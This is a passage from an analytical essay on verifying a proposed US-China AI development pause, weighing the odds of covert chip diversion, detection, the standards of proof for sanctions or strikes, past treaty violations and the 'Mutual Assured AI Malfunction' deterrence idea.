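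Gan's cheating follower secretly runs its whole normal research programme, which would take far more than 3% of its chips. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power. The same equations give a catch-up time of about 30 months, instead of 12, for a hidden project limited to 3% of the follower's usual research computing power. A small project may be harder to notice in any one month, but it has to stay hidden for longer. If the monthly chance of discovery were the same, monitoring with a 32% chance of finding a project over 12 months would have a 62% chance over 30.

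### Is a 10% chance of winning too low?

The AI Futures Project estimates that under Plan A, a hidden Chinese project would have less than a 10% chance of both staying undetected and advancing fast enough to win. It concludes that China would have no reason to start one.

The estimate depends heavily on how much a shortage of chips slows research. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that with a tenth of the computing power, an intelligence explosion would take six times as long, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. Under Gan's square-root rule, it would take about three times as long. The gap widens for smaller projects. With 1/200 of the computing power, research would take about 60 times as long if every tenfold cut slowed it sixfold, as in the AI Futures Project's best guess, but 14 times as long under Gan's rule.

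Even if the estimate is right, it isn't enough to support the conclusion. Suppose a hidden project has a 10% chance of winning, a 60% chance of discovery and a 30% chance of staying secret but achieving nothing useful. It would still be worthwhile if the gain from winning were more than six times the loss from discovery. A government that expected lasting military supremacy if it won, and a few years of sanctions if it was discovered, might accept those odds.

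### Whether slowing America is a reason to cheat

One reader of Plan A objected that China would benefit from signing the deal and running a covert project even if the project failed, because the deal would slow American progress. The reader therefore thought the chance of China doing this was much higher than 10%. But the 10% is the chance that a covert project would win, not the chance that China would start one.

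China would get this benefit by signing, whether or not it cheated, and might lose it if the United States discovered the project and left the deal. The American slowdown is therefore part of what China risks by cheating. If L is three times G and the slowdown is worth another two times G, the threshold falls from 25% to 1 ÷ 6, or 17%.

The argument for diversion would be stronger if China expected the deal to collapse soon, because it would then have less to lose. Astral Codex Ten notes that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The argument would also be stronger if discovery came after China had already benefited from most of the slowdown.

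The objection is more useful to a verifier as a warning about its initial estimate of how likely China is to comply. If China has a selfish reason to sign, its signature is weak evidence of whether it intends to comply.

The same reader suggested seeing Plan A as a trade in which the United States gives up part of its lead for several years of safety research, knowing that China will cheat a little and eventually leave. On that view, some cheating is acceptable if it is too small to change who is ahead.

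### Whether fear would prevent cheating

A participant in another discussion of Plan A expects that neither government would want a covert project. The participant argues that leaders frightened enough to accept such a deal would be afraid of building the technology themselves. These leaders would also see a more than 70% chance that spies would find the project, and would expect other countries to bomb it.

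Someone else replied that this gets the game theory wrong, because each country could still gain power by building an AI somewhat stronger than is best for everyone. If both were very afraid of AI, they would agree on a lower limit, but each would then be tempted to exceed it. The reply was that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it.

*The Manhattan Trap* treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if it were sure the other would too. Gan's model instead treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by advancing regardless of what the other does.

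Which game applies depends on the risk of catastrophe, because a high enough risk removes any gain from cheating, even if it goes undetected. In Gan's example, a secret advance carries a 20% chance of catastrophe. If that chance rose to 34%, the score for undetected cheating would fall from 3.2 to 2.5, the same as for keeping the agreement.

However, a government can choose how far to go. It might be too afraid to build a superintelligence in secret but willing to train a hacking model slightly above the permitted size. Fear therefore deters the most dangerous projects more than modest ones.

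Fear of catastrophe can also weaken the threat to rejoin the race, which is meant to deter cheating. Gan tried the model with the catastrophe risks from the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in disaster. With those risks, the leader at the start of the pause would rather keep waiting than rejoin the race, even after discovering that the follower had cheated. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it, and the agreement would need some other penalty.

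### How much proof is enough

Deciding how to respond to a suspected violation is similar to deciding whether to cheat. Suppose a response has benefit B if the project is real and does harm H if it isn't. Responding makes sense when the chance that the project is real is higher than H ÷ (H + B). The table applies this rule to three responses, with invented values for B and H. The last column uses the five imaginary methods from earlier.

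| Response | Harm if wrong ÷ benefit if right | Probability needed | Alarms needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand an inspection | 1/9 | 10% | 1 |
| Impose economic sanctions | 3 | 75% | 3 |
| Sabotage or bomb the site | 19 | 95% | 5 |

Good evidence of a diversion may fall short of proof. A reader quoted the AI Futures Project's estimate that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". The United States might still strongly suspect that some of these chips had been diverted, and it could demand an inspection on that basis. But other countries might refuse to join sanctions without seeing the evidence, and showing it might expose an informant.

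Waiting for better evidence can make a response too late. In Gan's model, a response works only if discovering the project and restarting takes less time than the follower needs to catch up. Discovering a project after ten months would be early enough if it began at the start of the pause, when catching up takes 12 months, but too late if it began a year into the pause.

Disputes between nuclear powers have taken much longer than that. In 1983 American satellites spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty limiting missile defences, and Moscow admitted the violation only in 1989. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile forbidden by the INF Treaty. Washington withdrew from the treaty five years later, after Russia had deployed the missile. In five years, the cluster of 84,000 H100-equivalents in the example could complete ten six-month training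 runs.

The Russian case also suggests that a great power may lose less from discovery than assumed above. Russia kept its missile and got out of a treaty it had complained about for years. If China expected to lose only half as much from discovery as it stood to gain from hiding computing power, the threshold would rise from 25% to 67%, and deterrence would require far better detection.

### Who decides, and what happens next

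Koopmanschap and Barten study technical checks and treat the question of who would settle disputes and punish violators as separate. They note that inspectors could, as a last resort, cut the power to a declared data centre. That would not stop a hidden cluster, but losing some declared computing power could be part of the violator's penalty.

Under MIRI's draft agreement, the response to a violation would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go as far as destroying the violator's AI infrastructure. In Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, each country could disable or destroy much of the other's computing power, knowing that the other could retaliate. *Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, argues that Plan A explains this threat in detail but gives almost no procedure for settling a disagreement before one country carries it out. When the two countries in the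 scenario disagree about whether to ban a new training method, the American president phones Xi, and they shout and bargain until Xi gives way.

The critic thinks governments would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy on those terms. China might also see no need for the deal. The critic estimates that America's lead in AI models is perhaps eight months, and is unsure whether it will grow or whether Beijing would consider it fatal. One of Plan A's authors replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than the current situation, and that whichever country was falling behind would have more reason to want a deal.

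The lack of a procedure is a serious gap, but it may be easier to fill for hidden chips than for research. Whether a building contains thousands of undeclared chips is a question of fact, while the danger of a training method is a matter of judgement. The two countries could therefore agree in advance that a certain amount of evidence automatically triggers an inspection, and that refusing the inspection brings a fixed penalty.

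The critic also worries that a country might use the threat for unrelated reasons. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, destroying both countries' chips could leave China relatively stronger, so an accusation of secret AI work might be only a pretext.

How officials respond may depend on how much time they think they have. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government on a race with China towards AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Bypassing them would also remove a chance to notice that the evidence was weak.

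### Deterrence without an agreement

Some strategists think that rivals could restrain each other without a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. Under this arrangement, if one country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks at first and eventually with missiles. Each country would hold back because it expected its rivals to sabotage any such attempt.

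This works only if rivals can see the project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they often couldn't. Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but a better algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although DeepSeek was a known company that published its work. Progress might also be too fast, or spread over too many laboratories, for spies to follow.

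Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. Or it might miss a real project and respond too late. Each country would also have a reason to attack first, because it would know that the other might attack on weak evidence. AI Frontiers adds that the spying needed to follow a rival's progress could raise tensions, because the same spies could steal the rival's methods.

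Warning signals are clearer in nuclear deterrence than in AI. As the critic of Plan A points out, radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows the other can do this. The equivalent warning for AI might be a panel of experts who disagree about whether a dangerous system is close.

The problem is worst for secret data centres. A threat to sabotage large, visible data centres could discourage China from racing openly, but it would also give China a reason to hide its most sensitive work. Foreign governments can't sabotage a cluster they haven't found, and if they found it, they would still have to judge whether the work inside was dangerous enough to justify an attack.
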